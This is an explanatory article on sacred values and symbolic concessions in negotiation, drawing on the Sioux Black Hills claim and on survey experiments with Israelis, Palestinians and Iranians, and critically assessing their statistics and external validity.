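# Symbolic concessions, recognition and reframing in negotiations over sacred values

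## What are sacred values and symbolic concessions?

Some disputes are over things, such as a holy place, a homeland or an admission of guilt, that at least one side will not exchange for money or any other material benefit. Researchers call these things sacred values, whether or not religion is involved. Since the 1990s, psychologists, anthropologists and political scientists have studied how people react to proposals to trade sacred values away. They have also asked whether an apology, an acknowledgement or a new description of the issue can help resolve a dispute when payment cannot. The Sioux claim to the Black Hills of South Dakota is a long-running example of a dispute over a sacred value.

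### The Black Hills

In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States reserved a large territory, including the Black Hills, for the Sioux alone, and agreed that no later cession of that land would be valid unless three-fourths of the adult Sioux men signed. Six years later an army expedition confirmed there was gold in the Hills. In the 1980 Supreme Court opinion reproduced by Justia, Justice Harry Blackmun recounts what followed. In 1875 a government commission offered to buy the Hills for $6 million or rent them for $400,000 a year. The Sioux leaders knew about the minerals and would not sell for less than $70 million, and the talks broke down. Congress then refused to fund any more food rations until the Sioux gave up the land. A second commission collected signatures from only about 10% of the adult men, but Congress made that "agreement" law anyway in 1877.

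The Sioux took another century to win in court. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of $17.1 million, the value of the land in 1877, plus interest from that year. The interest came to about $88 million, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*. The Sioux are among the poorest people in the country, but they have never taken the money, which keeps growing in a federal trust fund. It had passed $600 million by the late 1990s, according to Plains Humanities' *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*. Teaching American History now puts it above $2 billion, while other estimates are closer to $1 billion. The exact balance is not public, and the Oglala Sioux, one of the tribes concerned, want it to stay private.

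The tribes refuse the money because, they say, the land was never for sale and accepting the fund would amount to selling it (PBS, 2011). Nauman, in *Black Hills still not for sale*, quotes the Oglala president, Frank Star Comes Out, ruling out any exchange of "our holy lands" for money. In the same interview, he was open to talks between nations on ways to settle the claim without selling.

Most negotiation advice is meant for a different kind of dispute. In 1981, Roger Fisher and William Ury set out the interest-based approach, in which negotiators identify the interests behind each side's stated demands and then look for trades that serve both. If one farmer wants a field for its water and another wants it for grazing, they can divide the uses so that both benefit, and cash can cover any remaining difference. The anthropologist Scott Atran and the political scientist Robert Axelrod start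 from this approach in *Reframing Sacred Values* (2008), but argue that offering a trade over a sacred value makes settlement harder, because people hear an insult where the other side meant a compromise. The Black Hills record is good evidence that refusal continued as the sum grew, but it doesn't show whether the larger sum hardened the refusal. The main evidence on whether larger sums have that effect comes from field experiments with Israelis and Palestinians published in 2007.

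### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

A sacred value is one its holder refuses to trade for any material benefit, however large. The standard academic definition, from *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), adds that a community treats the value as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with ordinary goods is off limits. The paper's examples include faith in God, but also racial equality and the libertarian's commitment to personal autonomy.

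Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, argue that a mere comparison can offend because different relationships follow different rules. Families mostly share without keeping accounts, armies run on rank, friends take turns, and shops charge prices. Someone who asks their mother for the bill after Thanksgiving dinner has applied a restaurant's rules to a family, and she will take it as a bad joke or be hurt. Offering more money does not repair this kind of mistake. Fiske and Tetlock imagine an entrepreneur who bids $3 million for an old cemetery, graves included, to build a horror park, and who responds to resistance by raising the bid to $5 million. They write that "to compare is to destroy" because, on their account, a person who seriously prices a friendship or a child has already shown that they are not a true friend or parent.

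Tetlock and colleagues sort trade-offs by what stands on each side:

- In a **routine trade-off** both sides are ordinary goods, as when someone pays a cleaner.
- In a **taboo trade-off** a sacred value stands against something material. Selling a vote or a kidney is an example, and so is holy land for money.
- In a **tragic trade-off** two sacred values collide, as when a hospital has one liver and two dying children.

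They tested the first contrast on 127 students recruited from campus political groups between 1991 and 1994. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for taboo trade-offs and 2.68 for routine ones. The 12 libertarians in the sample hardly reacted to either. Their exact scores mean little with so few people, but the result fits the idea that what counts as sacred depends on the community rather than on the goods themselves.

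The second experiment matters more for negotiators. Tetlock and colleagues gave 228 people a story about a hospital manager named Robert. In the tragic version, he has to choose which of two boys will get a liver. In the taboo version, he can spend $1 million either on saving a boy called Johnny or on equipment and salaries. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and whether he decided easily or agonised. In the tragic version, readers were less outraged when he agonised (3.18) than when he found the choice easy (4.37). In the taboo version, they were more outraged when he agonised (4.48) than when he found it easy (3.23). Even when Robert saved Johnny, he drew more outrage if he had thought about it for a long time (3.43) than if he had done it at once (1.51).

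If this carries over to politics, a leader may get into trouble at home just by asking for a week to consider a generous cash offer for a holy site, but may look wise for spending that week torn between the site and the lives of the next generation. It is far from certain that it does carry over, because Robert is fictional, his readers had no stake in the hospital, and Atran and Axelrod point out that much of the early work relied on American college students.

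### How researchers recognise a sacred value

Anyone can call a value sacred, so researchers need signs that do not depend on the label. Many of these signs come from *Protected Values* (1997), in which Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca use the term "protected values" for values that resist trade-offs, especially with money. They proposed that such values come from rules about actions, so that people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its results. They predicted that people with protected values would be insensitive to quantity, see the rule as a moral obligation, care about who performs the action, get angry at the thought of a trade, and tend to deny, through wishful thinking, that any trade is necessary. In their five studies, each of these properties was associated with resistance to trade-offs.

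The most direct test of a sacred value is to ask whether any benefit would be large enough to make someone compromise it. *Psychology out of the Laboratory* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2011) reports that Atran put a version of this question to Farhin, an Indonesian militant. Atran asked what he would do if a rich relative offered a lot of money to the cause in return for cancelling, or just postponing, a martyrdom action. Farhin asked whether this was a joke and said he "would throw the money in his face." He rejected even a delay, although the money would have gone to his own cause. The interview clearly illustrates the kind of refusal the test is meant to detect, but one committed fighter's answer is little evidence of how common such refusals are.

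Quantity insensitivity is less obvious. *What's bad is easy*, a later article on taboo values, illustrates it with the view that a single abortion is as bad as many. This makes sense if the wrong lies in doing the act at all, since the first act already breaks the rule. But quantity insensitivity is a less reliable marker than the others. In *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* (2007), psychologists measured preferences by two methods and reproduced the earlier pattern with only one. A researcher who relied on this marker alone could misclassify people because of how the questions were asked.

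People can also object more to a payment as it gets larger, the opposite of what an economist would expect. In 2005 Ginges and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza about a family that asks for compensation after a relative dies in a suicide attack. The amount requested was randomly set at 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 Jordanian dinars. Respondents generally disliked the idea, and they disliked it more as the amount rose, whether or not they approved of suicide attacks. Atran and Axelrod report from follow-up interviews that people could accept a small sum for a lost wage earner or a demolished house, but that a large sum made it look as though the dead man had acted for pay. Some money may therefore be acceptable even in this case, if it does not look like a price.

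The remaining sign of a sacred value is outrage at the offer. It is easy to misread, because a house seller may also be furious at a low bid. But the seller calms down when the bid goes up, so outrage is most informative when researchers also test whether a higher offer reduces it.

Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues observe that people who hold a protected value act as if it had infinite utility, but they doubt that the idea is coherent. Taken literally, an infinite value would outweigh everything else whenever there was any chance of affecting it, so a parent who gave a child's life infinite weight could never drive the child to school. Baron and Spranca's proposal avoids much of this difficulty, because a person can completely obey the rule "never sell the Black Hills" by not selling, and still have time and money for other things. It also explains the Sioux position fairly well. Refusing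 the government's cheque does not bring back the land it took long ago, but cashing the cheque would be something the Sioux themselves had done.

### Symbolic concession, recognition and reframing

If a bigger payment will not help, one side could instead offer a **symbolic concession**, a statement or gesture in which it gives up something in values or standing but adds no material benefit to the deal. A hypothetical example in the Black Hills dispute would be an apology from Congress, without land or money, for breaking the 1868 treaty. In apologizing, legislators would concede that their country took the site of Mount Rushmore dishonestly.

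**Recognition** is open acknowledgement that the other side's identity, standing or values are legitimate. On 21 March 2026, US Forest Service officials and leaders of the Great Sioux Nation tribes hiked up Black Elk Peak, in the Black Hills, and held a ceremony where they signed a memorandum on joint stewardship of more than 13,000 acres (Bull, 2026, *Environmental stewardship*). The ceremony treated the tribes as governments with standing in the Hills. The memorandum also gives them a practical role in looking after the forest, so the ceremony was not purely symbolic.

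The 1980 judgment is an awkward case. The courts acknowledged that the government had wronged the Sioux, which is recognition of a sort. But they treated the wrong as a taking of property, for which the remedy is compensation, so the acknowledgement came with a sum of money.

**Reframing** means changing how an issue is described, or which value it is placed under, so that a settlement no longer counts as betrayal. By June 2026, all nine tribes in South Dakota had voted to develop legislation that would return federal land in the Black Hills to the Oceti Sakowin, the Sioux people's own name for their nation (Perez 2026, *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal*). The advocacy group NDN Collective calls the draft an early one and presents it as a way to protect sacred sites and drinking water and to manage the land better. The draft would leave private property alone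 and would not settle the treaty claims, according to *All nine South Dakota tribes back Black Hills land return effort*, published by Buffalo's Fire. Described this way, the proposal lets tribal councils vote yes without selling anything and senators vote yes without evicting homeowners, though Congress may not see it that way.

A single act can fit more than one of these three ideas. An apology for breaking the treaty, for example, would be a symbolic concession that also recognises the Sioux account of their history. A symbolic concession is defined by what the side making it gives up and by its lack of material content, while recognition is defined by what the speaker acknowledges. Reframing concerns how people describe a deal, and the deal can include material things such as a million acres of forest.

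How hard a symbolic concession is to make depends on the values of whoever makes it. Atran and Axelrod give the example of allowing Muslim headscarves in French state schools. Most Americans would think this trivial, and the gesture might be welcome across the Muslim world. But many French people see religious dress in school as an affront to equality, a core value of their republic, so they would be compromising their own sacred value to honor someone else's.

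### The "pseudo-sacred" view

Many policymakers doubt that sacred values exist in the strong sense. According to Atran and Axelrod, these policymakers argue that resources are scarce and nobody can devote all their time and energy to a single value, so a trade is always possible and the value is only "pseudo-sacred". On this view, people who refuse an offer want either a better one or something different, such as glory or votes. Gibson's *Making Sense of the Sacred* describes negotiators who likewise assume that no trade-off is taboo given the right incentives.

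Some researchers who study sacred values concede that people may hold them less absolutely than they claim. Tetlock and colleagues note that a community's declarations are stated preferences, which its members' choices may contradict. Baron and Leshner (2000) say that parties to a negotiation often falsely profess protected values as a ploy, and ask whether sincere ones are as absolute as they first sound. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone has redescribed it as a routine or tragic one. This finding is encouraging for anyone who hopes to reframe a dispute, but it also suggests that the original refusal depended partly on how the trade-off was worded.

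Atran and Axelrod reply that anyone can explain a refusal after the fact by inventing a hidden reward, and that such an explanation predicts nothing. This seems right, but it only answers the loose version of the view. The stricter version predicts that people will accept if the offer is raised, and researchers have since tested this.

The Sioux record offers evidence for both camps. In 1875, Sioux leaders named a figure of $70 million. In PBS's *Why the Sioux Are Refusing $1.3 Billion*, the Sioux object that the fund is worth far less than the land, which sounds like a complaint about price. Some tribal members have sued to get their share, and in 2007 the columnist Tim Giago urged tribal leaders to agree on a new bill before Washington made the decision for them. Yet poor communities have refused a fortune held in their name for more than four decades. The $70 million was also more than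 ten times what the government had offered, so it could have been a genuine price or a polite way to refuse.

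## What did experiments with Israelis, Palestinians and Iranians find?

Testing whether a bigger offer hardens a refusal requires varying the offer at random, which nobody did with the Sioux. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, did this in experiments within surveys of three groups in the West Bank and Gaza: Jewish settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. Many of the settlers would have to leave their homes to make room for a Palestinian state. The refugees claimed a right to return to land inside Israel. Half of the students identified with the Islamist movement Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

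All participants opposed the proposed compromises, but some opposed them more absolutely than others. The researchers classed settlers as moral absolutists if they thought the Jewish people must never give up part of the Land of Israel, no matter how great the benefit. They judged refugees by their views on the right of return, and counted students as absolutists if they thought neither that right nor Jerusalem could ever be traded.

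### Three versions of a peace deal

Each group took part in two experiments. In each experiment, a random third of the respondents read a taboo deal, in which their own side compromised on something important in exchange for peace. Another third read the same deal with a material incentive added. The rest read it with a symbolic concession from the other side instead. The table paraphrases one experiment from each group.

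| | Settlers | Students | Refugees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 601 | 719 | 535 |
| Absolutists | 46% | 54% | over 80% |
| Taboo deal | Israel gives up 99% of Judea and Samaria (the West Bank) and takes in no refugees; there are two states | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's "sacred and historic right" to Israel; there are two states | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's right to Israel; there are two states, and refugees may settle only in the Palestinian one |
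| Added incentive | The United States gives Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel pays Palestine $1 billion a year for 10 years | Palestinians live in peace and prosperity, without fear of Israeli violence |
| Added symbolic concession | Palestinians give up their claims to the right of return, which is sacred to them | Israel recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for all the wrongs done to them | Israel symbolically recognises the historic legitimacy of the right of return |

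The researchers tried to write symbolic concessions that would have no practical effect. Under the settlers' deal, for example, Israel would already take in no refugees, so a Palestinian renunciation of the right of return would not keep anyone else out.

### What the extra terms did

Adding an incentive to the deal made non-absolutists less angry about it and less supportive of violence against it, as an economist would expect, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. This split appeared in all four experiments with students and settlers, and the incentive also backfired among absolutist refugees.

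In the second settler experiment, the incentive was a life free of war and terrorism instead of money, and absolutists still reacted worse to the deal that included it. It is hard to call peace a bribe, so the effect seems to extend beyond offers of money.

Symbolic concessions reduced anger or disgust among absolutists in all three groups. The evidence on violence is less consistent. Absolutist refugees predicted less support for violent opposition among their own people when Israel made a concession. The pattern was less clear among absolutist settlers, and Ginges and colleagues report no such drop for students. The concessions did not seem to make people more confident that the two sides would carry out the deal.

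Ginges and colleagues report the size of the effects as the number by which a symbolic concession from the other side multiplied the odds of an extreme reaction. A multiplier of 1 would mean no change. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Group | Extreme reaction | Odds multiplier | Rough 95% range | Wald statistic | Printed P | P implied by the Wald statistic |
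|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Intense anger and disgust | 0.518 | 0.31 to 0.88 | 6.041 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Settlers | Intense support for violence | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.71 | 6.779 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Refugees | Joy at news of a suicide attack | 0.519 | 0.32 to 0.85 | 6.893 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

The ranges and the last column are calculated from the published multipliers and Wald statistics, assuming the usual one degree of freedom. A larger Wald statistic means stronger evidence that a result is not due to chance, so it should come with a smaller P value. But the refugees have both a larger Wald statistic and a larger P value than the settlers. The settlers' printed P value is probably a misprint for 0.009, which would still be well below the usual threshold of 0.05.

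The multipliers are easier to understand as probabilities. Ginges and colleagues counted a student's anger as intense if it was at least one standard deviation above the average. About 16% of people score that high in a bell-shaped distribution, so 16% is a rough but reasonable guess for the baseline. A 16% probability means odds of 0.16 to 0.84, or 0.19. Multiplying by 0.518 gives odds of about 0.099, or a probability of 9%. On this assumption, a symbolic concession from Israel would reduce the number of intensely angry students from 16 in every 100 to nine. With the same baseline, the settlers' multiplier gives a probability between 4% and 5%.

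Changes of this size could matter politically. Ginges and colleagues point out that Hamas won the popular vote in the 2006 Palestinian legislative election by only 44% to 41%. But all three outcomes in the table are extreme reactions, and a settler who no longer supports violence against a deal may still vote against it.

### Weak points in the design

Most of the P values come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the direction the researchers predicted and so halve the usual figure. This is defensible when the prediction comes first, and most of the results would also be significant on two-tailed tests. The difference in the settlers' average support for violence would not be, because its one-tailed P value of about 0.06 becomes about 0.12 on a two-tailed test. The multiplier of 0.25 is therefore less reliable than it first seems, especially as only about 90 absolutist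 settlers saw each version of the deal.

Only one of the six experiments included an apology, and in that one Israel also recognised the Palestinians' right to a state, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the apology. Of the other five symbolic concessions, two were acts of recognition and three were renunciations, such as Israel giving up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank. Some participants may have seen a practical benefit in a renunciation, since an enemy who has formally dropped a claim may be less likely to fight for it later. The flat confidence ratings are evidence against this, but they don't rule it out.

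No version of the deal combined a symbolic concession with a material incentive, although a real settlement would almost certainly contain both. An apology might make the money acceptable, but it might also look bought. Six years later, Atran still listed the first possibility as a hypothesis in *Mutual Influence of Moral Values, Mental Models and Social Dynamics* (2013), a report to the US Air Force, which had helped fund the research.

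The researchers randomly assigned the deals, but they did not randomly assign participants' beliefs. Absolutists may differ from other participants in religion, party or past losses, and any of these could explain why they reacted differently to money. The article also gives the effects of symbolic concessions only for absolutists, so it is unclear whether such concessions work especially well on people with sacred values or equally well on everyone.

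### Payments to bombers' families

Separate evidence comes from a question about compensating the families of suicide bombers, to which Palestinians objected more as the sum rose. Ginges and Atran (2009), in *What Motivates Participation in Violent Political Action*, report that interviewers asked 1,266 Palestinian Muslim adults this question in their homes. More than 90% found the family's request unacceptable. The trend across the three sums was statistically significant (P = 0.014), but because so many people were already opposed, it probably reflects stronger objections more than it reflects more people objecting.

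Ginges and Atran caution that the question used the word "martyr", which already implies sacrifice, and that respondents may have been posturing. Also, unlike in a negotiation, nobody was offering the family money to give something up. The result is better evidence that Palestinians object to putting a price on such a death than that a bigger offer would wreck a peace deal.

Atran and Axelrod's article includes a stranger result from 720 Palestinians recruited on 14 university campuses. On a scale from 1 (certainly acceptable) to 4 (certainly unacceptable), respondents rated delaying a bombing indefinitely to look after a sick father as more acceptable (2.05) than delaying it because the bomber's whole family would probably die in retaliation (2.35). Counting lives would give the opposite ranking. Atran and Axelrod report that people with sacred values produced this ranking, while others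 preferred to save the whole family. They suggest that caring for a father is a duty, but backing down under threat looks like cowardice. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why, for both reasons, respondents rated a one-month delay as less acceptable than an indefinite one. The wording of the questions may have influenced the answers more than the researchers intended.

### What leaders said

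Leaders have to negotiate the whole deal, including land and security. For *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (2007), Atran, Axelrod and Davis took similar proposals to leaders in Syria, Israel and the Palestinian territories in February 2007, and asked 14 of them to confirm statements for publication. The leaders reacted to deals with nothing added and to offers of money much as the absolutists in the surveys had. They differed on symbolic concessions, which they considered necessary for starting serious talks on material issues but not enough on their own.

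Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace without the right of return. When the interviewers added substantial American aid for rebuilding, he replied, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." But he called an Israeli apology important, "but only as a beginning", because Palestinians had lost houses and land and something had to be done about that.

Binyamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, was similarly asked whether he would seriously consider two states along the 1967 borders if all the major Palestinian factions, including Hamas, recognised the Jewish people's right to an independent state in the region. He said yes, but the Palestinians would have to show they meant it by changing their textbooks and their anti-Semitic portrayals of Jews. He also wanted the border moved so that shoulder-fired missiles could not reach Ben Gurion Airport. *How Words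 Could End a War* (Atran and Ginges, 2009), which retold the interview for a general audience, ended the quotation before this last demand. The shorter version makes recognition look more powerful than it was, since Netanyahu also wanted a safer border.

Other interviewees also wanted an apology or recognition before discussing terms. Ghazi Hamad, then the spokesman for the Hamas-led government, said that Israel should apologise for the Palestinian "tragedy in 1948", after which the two sides could discuss negotiating over the right of return. Isaac Ben Israel, a former Israeli air force general, said that Israel could deal once it felt Hamas had recognised its right to exist as a Jewish state. Each man wanted the other side to make the first statement, and the interviews contain no proposal for resolving this.

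Atran and colleagues tried one small exchange in May 2007. Hamas would renounce the article of its covenant that cites *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an anti-Semitic forgery, and Israel would renounce the old slogan "A land without people for a people without land". Leaders on both sides acknowledged that what they would be renouncing was false, and accepted that hearing the other side do the same could be a psychological breakthrough. Then fighting among Palestinians in Gaza halted the discussions.

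*What Sustains Wars* (Atran, 2025) reports that in later interviews, the Hamas leaders Ismail Haniyeh and Khaled Meshaal indicated that they could accept less than the full right of return in practice if it stayed non-negotiable in principle. They wanted a sincere Israeli apology, the return of a token number of refugees, and *diya*, a customary payment to victims or their heirs. This is close to the combination that the 2007 experiments did not test, and it suggests that money may be acceptable if it comes as redress for a wrong. But Ramadan Shallah, the head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, told interviewers in 2009 that he would never accept Israel's existence.

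These answers are weaker evidence than the surveys. The interviewees were few, each heard all the versions of the deal in turn, and all had political reasons to sound firm or reasonable. Atran acknowledges that they may have been posturing.

### Iran's nuclear programme

*Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009) examined whether an issue much newer than Jerusalem or the right of return could become sacred. It surveyed 75 Iranians online, in English, about ending their country's nuclear programme. About half said this would be acceptable if the benefits were great enough, and only eight ruled it out whatever the benefits. These eight predicted more public anger at a deal that included $40 billion from the European Union than at the same deal without it. The researchers argue that an effect has to be large to be statistically significant in such a small group. That is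 true, but for the same reason small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they find.

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,418 Iranians in Farsi about nuclear energy in a much larger follow-up, *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*. Of these, 14% (193 people) opposed stopping the programme no matter how great the benefits. In the basic deal, Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear energy programmes and surrender their facilities to the United Nations. A second version added $40 billion for Iran from the UN, and a third added a threat of further UN sanctions if Iran refused.

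Absolutists reacted about equally to the money and the threat, so the researchers combined the two groups and compared them with people who saw the basic deal. Absolutists approved of the deal less and expected more public anger when it included either addition. The anger result is fairly solid (P = 0.013), but the approval result is borderline (one-tailed P = 0.04). The additions did not change how everyone else reacted. The backfire effect remained after the researchers adjusted for how misleading people thought the deal was, so suspicion of a trick probably does not explain it.

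A parallel survey of 579 Iranians asked about nuclear weapons instead. Almost the same share, 13%, were absolutists, but neither money nor sanctions made them more hostile to the deal. Dehghani and colleagues connect this to the government's claim that nuclear energy was a national right and to many religious leaders' declarations that using nuclear weapons was forbidden. They may be right, but the weapons survey included only 75 absolutists, so it could easily have missed a modest backfire. A direct test of whether the pattern differed between energy and weapons was inconclusive for anger (P = 0.07) and found no significant difference for approval (P = 0.55).

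The samples were also unusual. In the energy survey, 83% of respondents were men, 76% had at least a bachelor's degree and 44% lived outside Iran. Across the two surveys, absolutists were more common inside the country than abroad (15% against 10%) and more common in rural provinces than in big cities, so the surveys may understate how many Iranians are absolutists. The bigger gap for negotiators is that no version of the deal included an apology or any recognition of Iran's standing, so the effect of either is unknown. The effect of Israel's matching sacrifice is also unknown, because it appeared in every version.

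### Later studies

The group kept surveying Israelis and Palestinians, and Atran puts the total at more than 5,000 people between 2004 and 2013. Later summaries do not always match the original article. Atran and Ginges told their general audience that every respondent saw all three deals in order, which would have let people compare the offers. In the 2007 article, a different random third of respondents judged each deal, and Atran's 2025 essay also has different people judging different deals. But that essay describes the symbolic concession offered to refugees as an Israeli apology. In the wording published in 2007, refugees read about Israel either renouncing its claim to the West Bank or recognising the right of return. Neither version included an apology, so anyone who relies on the summaries will overestimate the evidence for apologies.

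Members of the group have also studied sacred values in the dispute over the Babri Mosque in India and in arguments about Islamic law in Indonesia, and have interviewed people in Chile and Guatemala. Atran uses more recent surveys in Morocco, Spain, Taiwan and Gaza to predict who will fight, go to prison or lose a job for a cause. In Taiwan in 2025, for example, researchers questioned 613 reservists, first responders and others whom an invasion would directly involve, and found that 49% held democracy sacred and also felt that their own identity was inseparable from Taiwan's. He does not report testing in these surveys whether an opponent's symbolic concession would change anyone's mind.

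## Do survey answers predict what happens in real negotiations?

**External validity** is the degree to which a study's result holds for other people, in other settings and in real decisions. The results of the 2007 experiments with Israelis and Palestinians might not carry over to a real negotiation because the deals were hypothetical, the respondents reported outrage without having to act on it, hardly any of them would ever negotiate for their side, and they all belonged to one conflict.

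### How firm are professed sacred values?

A person who calls a value absolute may not have thought of an exception yet. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) tested this by asking people to find exceptions. In the first experiment, Leshner read 13 situations to 50 students in Philadelphia, such as electing a politician who has made racist comments or cutting down an old-growth forest. On average, the students said 57% of these would be unacceptable however great the benefits. Nine in ten ruled out a manufacturer dumping its trash in a local river. When Leshner asked them to think of a benefit that would justify each action, they came up with one about half the time, but they withdrew only about 10% of their absolute answers.

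A later online experiment with 63 people produced a bigger change. Some participants had to look for exceptions on half of the issues, and the share of those issues they treated as absolute fell from 48% to 34%. Their answers on the other issues hardly changed. In another experiment, the overall share fell only from 57% to 54%, partly because some people became stricter about issues on which nobody had challenged them.

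The kind of exception people think of also matters. In the experiment with 63 people, participants found 33 exceptions to values they had called absolute. In 20 of these they exchanged like for like, for example by sacrificing some species to save more species. Only nine exceptions involved a different kind of benefit, and even that could be something like human lives. Baron and Leshner note that earlier questions about like-for-like exchanges may have suggested such answers. Still, most of these exceptions look more like tragic trade-offs than taboo ones, so they are poor evidence that people would trade these values for money.

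In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) had 212 business students take part in a mock negotiation, using a case that resembles the Black Hills dispute. The students negotiated in pairs, as a logging company and a Dakota tribe, over four groves of trees on sacred land. Before the talks, some students wrote as passionately as they could about the principles at stake, while others wrote about how they would approach the negotiation. If the talks failed, the two sides would go to court. The researchers told some pairs that each side had a 25% chance of losing in court, and the other pairs that each side had a 75% chance.

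When both sides expected to win in court, 21% of the pairs who had written about principles failed to reach a deal, compared with 4% of the others. The people who had written about principles also liked their opponents less and found them less credible. When both sides expected to lose, all the pairs who had written about principles reached a deal, while 8% of the others did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that some values are "pseudo-sacred", meaning that people refuse to trade them only when they have a good alternative to a deal.

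This is thin evidence for such a broad idea. Judging by the group sizes, the rates of 21% and 4% represent about five deadlocked pairs and one. Tenbrunsel and colleagues report the difference as significant, but their F statistic of 3.91 implies a P value of about 0.053, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Also, a student who followed the tribe's score sheet was not defending a sacred value in the usual sense, because two educational facilities made up for one grove. The tribe lost 800 points for each grove that the company cut down completely and gained 400 for each facility that the company paid for.

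Even if the result is real, it doesn't show that people would sell the land. A tribe that loses in court loses all four groves, so a deal that saves two of them protects the land better than refusing does. Someone who compromises for this reason might still turn down money. Tenbrunsel and colleagues acknowledge that a bad alternative to a deal may threaten a sacred value more than a concession would.

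The larger Iranian survey provides a rough check with people who had more at stake. The threat of further UN sanctions made refusing the nuclear deal a worse option, yet absolutists reacted to it about as badly as they did to an offer of $40 billion. The threat may have failed to soften them because it came from outsiders who were deliberately making refusal worse.

Atran and Axelrod's criticism that much early research relied on American college students also applies here. A student loses nothing if a fictional forest is cut down, and a negotiation class teaches people to make deals. Tenbrunsel and colleagues concede both points and expect deadlock to be more common in real disputes. But people with real stakes also have more reason to exaggerate. A settler facing eviction is surely more committed than a business student, but may also hope that a defiant answer will reach the government.

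### From imaginary deals to real votes

Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant and then cast a secret ballot. The practice ended in 2003, but records of thousands of real decisions remained. In 2014, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto imitated these votes in a survey, in which 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities each made ten decisions about invented applicants (*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, 2015).

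In the real referendums, the applicant's country of origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. Some survey formats reproduced this and other effects much better than others. The table shows how far the survey estimates were from the real effects of 21 applicant characteristics.

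| Survey format | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two applicants side by side in a table; respondents could accept both | 2 | 9 |
| One applicant, described in a paragraph | 4 | 17 |
| Two applicants side by side; respondents had to choose one | 4 | 21 |
| Same forced choice, but with students and staff at a Zurich university | 7 | 28 |

The single-paragraph format looked most like the real leaflets, but responses to it showed no clear effect of applicants' origin. Hainmueller and colleagues suspect that people weren't paying enough attention, since 72% of those who saw this format accepted all ten applicants, compared with 56% of those who saw the best format.

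Respondents in the 2007 experiments also judged one deal at a time. If they missed some of the differences between versions because they weren't paying close attention, as seems to have happened in Switzerland, money and symbolic concessions may have larger effects than Ginges and colleagues found. The poor match from the university sample is also a reason to prefer surveys of settlers and refugees to experiments on American students.

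Surveys are worse at predicting how many people will say no. Even the best Swiss format predicted that voters would reject 21% of the actual applicants, but they rejected 37%. A survey experiment on a peace deal may therefore correctly identify which terms make the deal more popular but wrongly predict whether it would win a referendum.

The Swiss study was also an easier test than a peace deal would be. Hainmueller and colleagues analysed respondents who said they had voted in such referendums, so these people were repeating a decision they had made in real life, whereas no settler had ever voted on giving up 99% of the West Bank. The leaflet also contained most of what Swiss voters knew about an applicant, but Palestinians would hear about an Israeli apology alongside weeks of commentary from people trying to discredit it.

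### From outrage to action

Ginges and colleagues measured anger and support for violence, but most angry people never do anything violent. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* cites psychological theory that people's intentions predict behaviour less well when acting is risky or largely outside their control. Both conditions apply to violent resistance against a peace deal, so probably far fewer people would take part in it than say they support it, although a small violent minority could still wreck an agreement.

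Atran and his collaborators used brain scans partly to find out whether people who say they would die for a value really think about it differently. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, surveyed 146 men from the Pakistani community in Barcelona to find those who agreed with jihadism, approved of violence against civilians and were willing to advocate or use violence themselves. Of the 45 who met all three criteria, 30 agreed to a scan, and all 30 supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

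In the scanner, the men rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. For sacred values, their average rating was 6.59 out of 7, and they showed less activity in brain regions that earlier studies had linked to weighing costs and benefits. Hamid and colleagues argue that such differences rule out posturing. That claim seems too strong, because each of these regions has many functions, and less activity might mean only that the men found the question easy. The scans are some evidence that the men weren't calculating each answer afresh, but rating one's willingness to fight is very different from fighting.

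Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, chose their participants in a similar way. They surveyed 535 young men from the Moroccan community in and around Barcelona and selected the 267 who were willing to support jihadist causes through violent protest, money or fighting. The 38 who agreed to a brain scan endorsed militant jihadism more strongly than the rest of the 267. Sacred values were associated with more activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which earlier work had linked to retrieving rules. Hamid and colleagues, by contrast, had found less activity in the inferior frontal gyrus.

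The more useful result from Pretus and colleagues is that men who had been socially excluded became more willing to fight and die for values they did not hold sacred. Before the scan, half of the men had played a two-minute online ball game in which three players with Spanish names almost never threw them the ball. With 19 men in each group, this result is only suggestive, but treating people as outsiders may make them more rigid about issues on which they might otherwise compromise.

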